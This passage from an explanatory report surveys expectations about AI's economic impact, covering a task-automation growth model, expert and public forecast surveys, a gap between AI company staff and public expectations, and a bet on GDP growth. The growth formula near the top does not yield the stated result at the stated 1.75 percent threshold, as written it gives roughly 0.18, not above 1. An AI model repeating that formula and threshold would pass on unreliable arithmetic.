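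Jones and Tonetti's model suggests a fourth indicator, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They put it at about 1.7 percent for US business and 4 percent for the computer industry. In the version of the model where human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, growth eventually explodes if

(0.5 + 1.43 × share taken over each year) ÷ 3

is greater than 1. That happens at about 1.75 percent, a hair above the historical rate. The data behind the 1.7 are much too rough to show which side of the line the economy is on, but a rise toward 3 or 4 percent would be a better warning than any productivity figure. None of the Fed staff's indicators measures it directly.

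### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median respondent in each group expected GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

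Experts expected growth of around 4 percent by 2050 if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists expected 3.5 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Even if the technology arrives, most of these experts don't expect growth near 10 percent.

In the survey, disagreement about how capable AI will become explained only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts. Most of the rest came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy. This contradicts O'Neill and colleagues, who attribute the spread of forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting human-level AI while most economists don't. A new model release will therefore resolve little of the disagreement between these experts, and productivity data can't yet resolve the rest.

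Views about capability matter more in the gap between AI companies' forecasts and the public's. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The staff see the technology up close, but their jobs are also unusually easy to automate. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy.

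Between them, two autumn surveys found optimism about gains from AI but little expectation of upheaval. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, reported by Huxiu, 54 percent thought that many or nearly all G20 economies would see significant gains from AI within ten years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, about 80 percent of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much as it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

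Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will not grow 15 percent in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports odds of four to one against, so someone taking the other side should think such growth is at least 20 percent likely. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.
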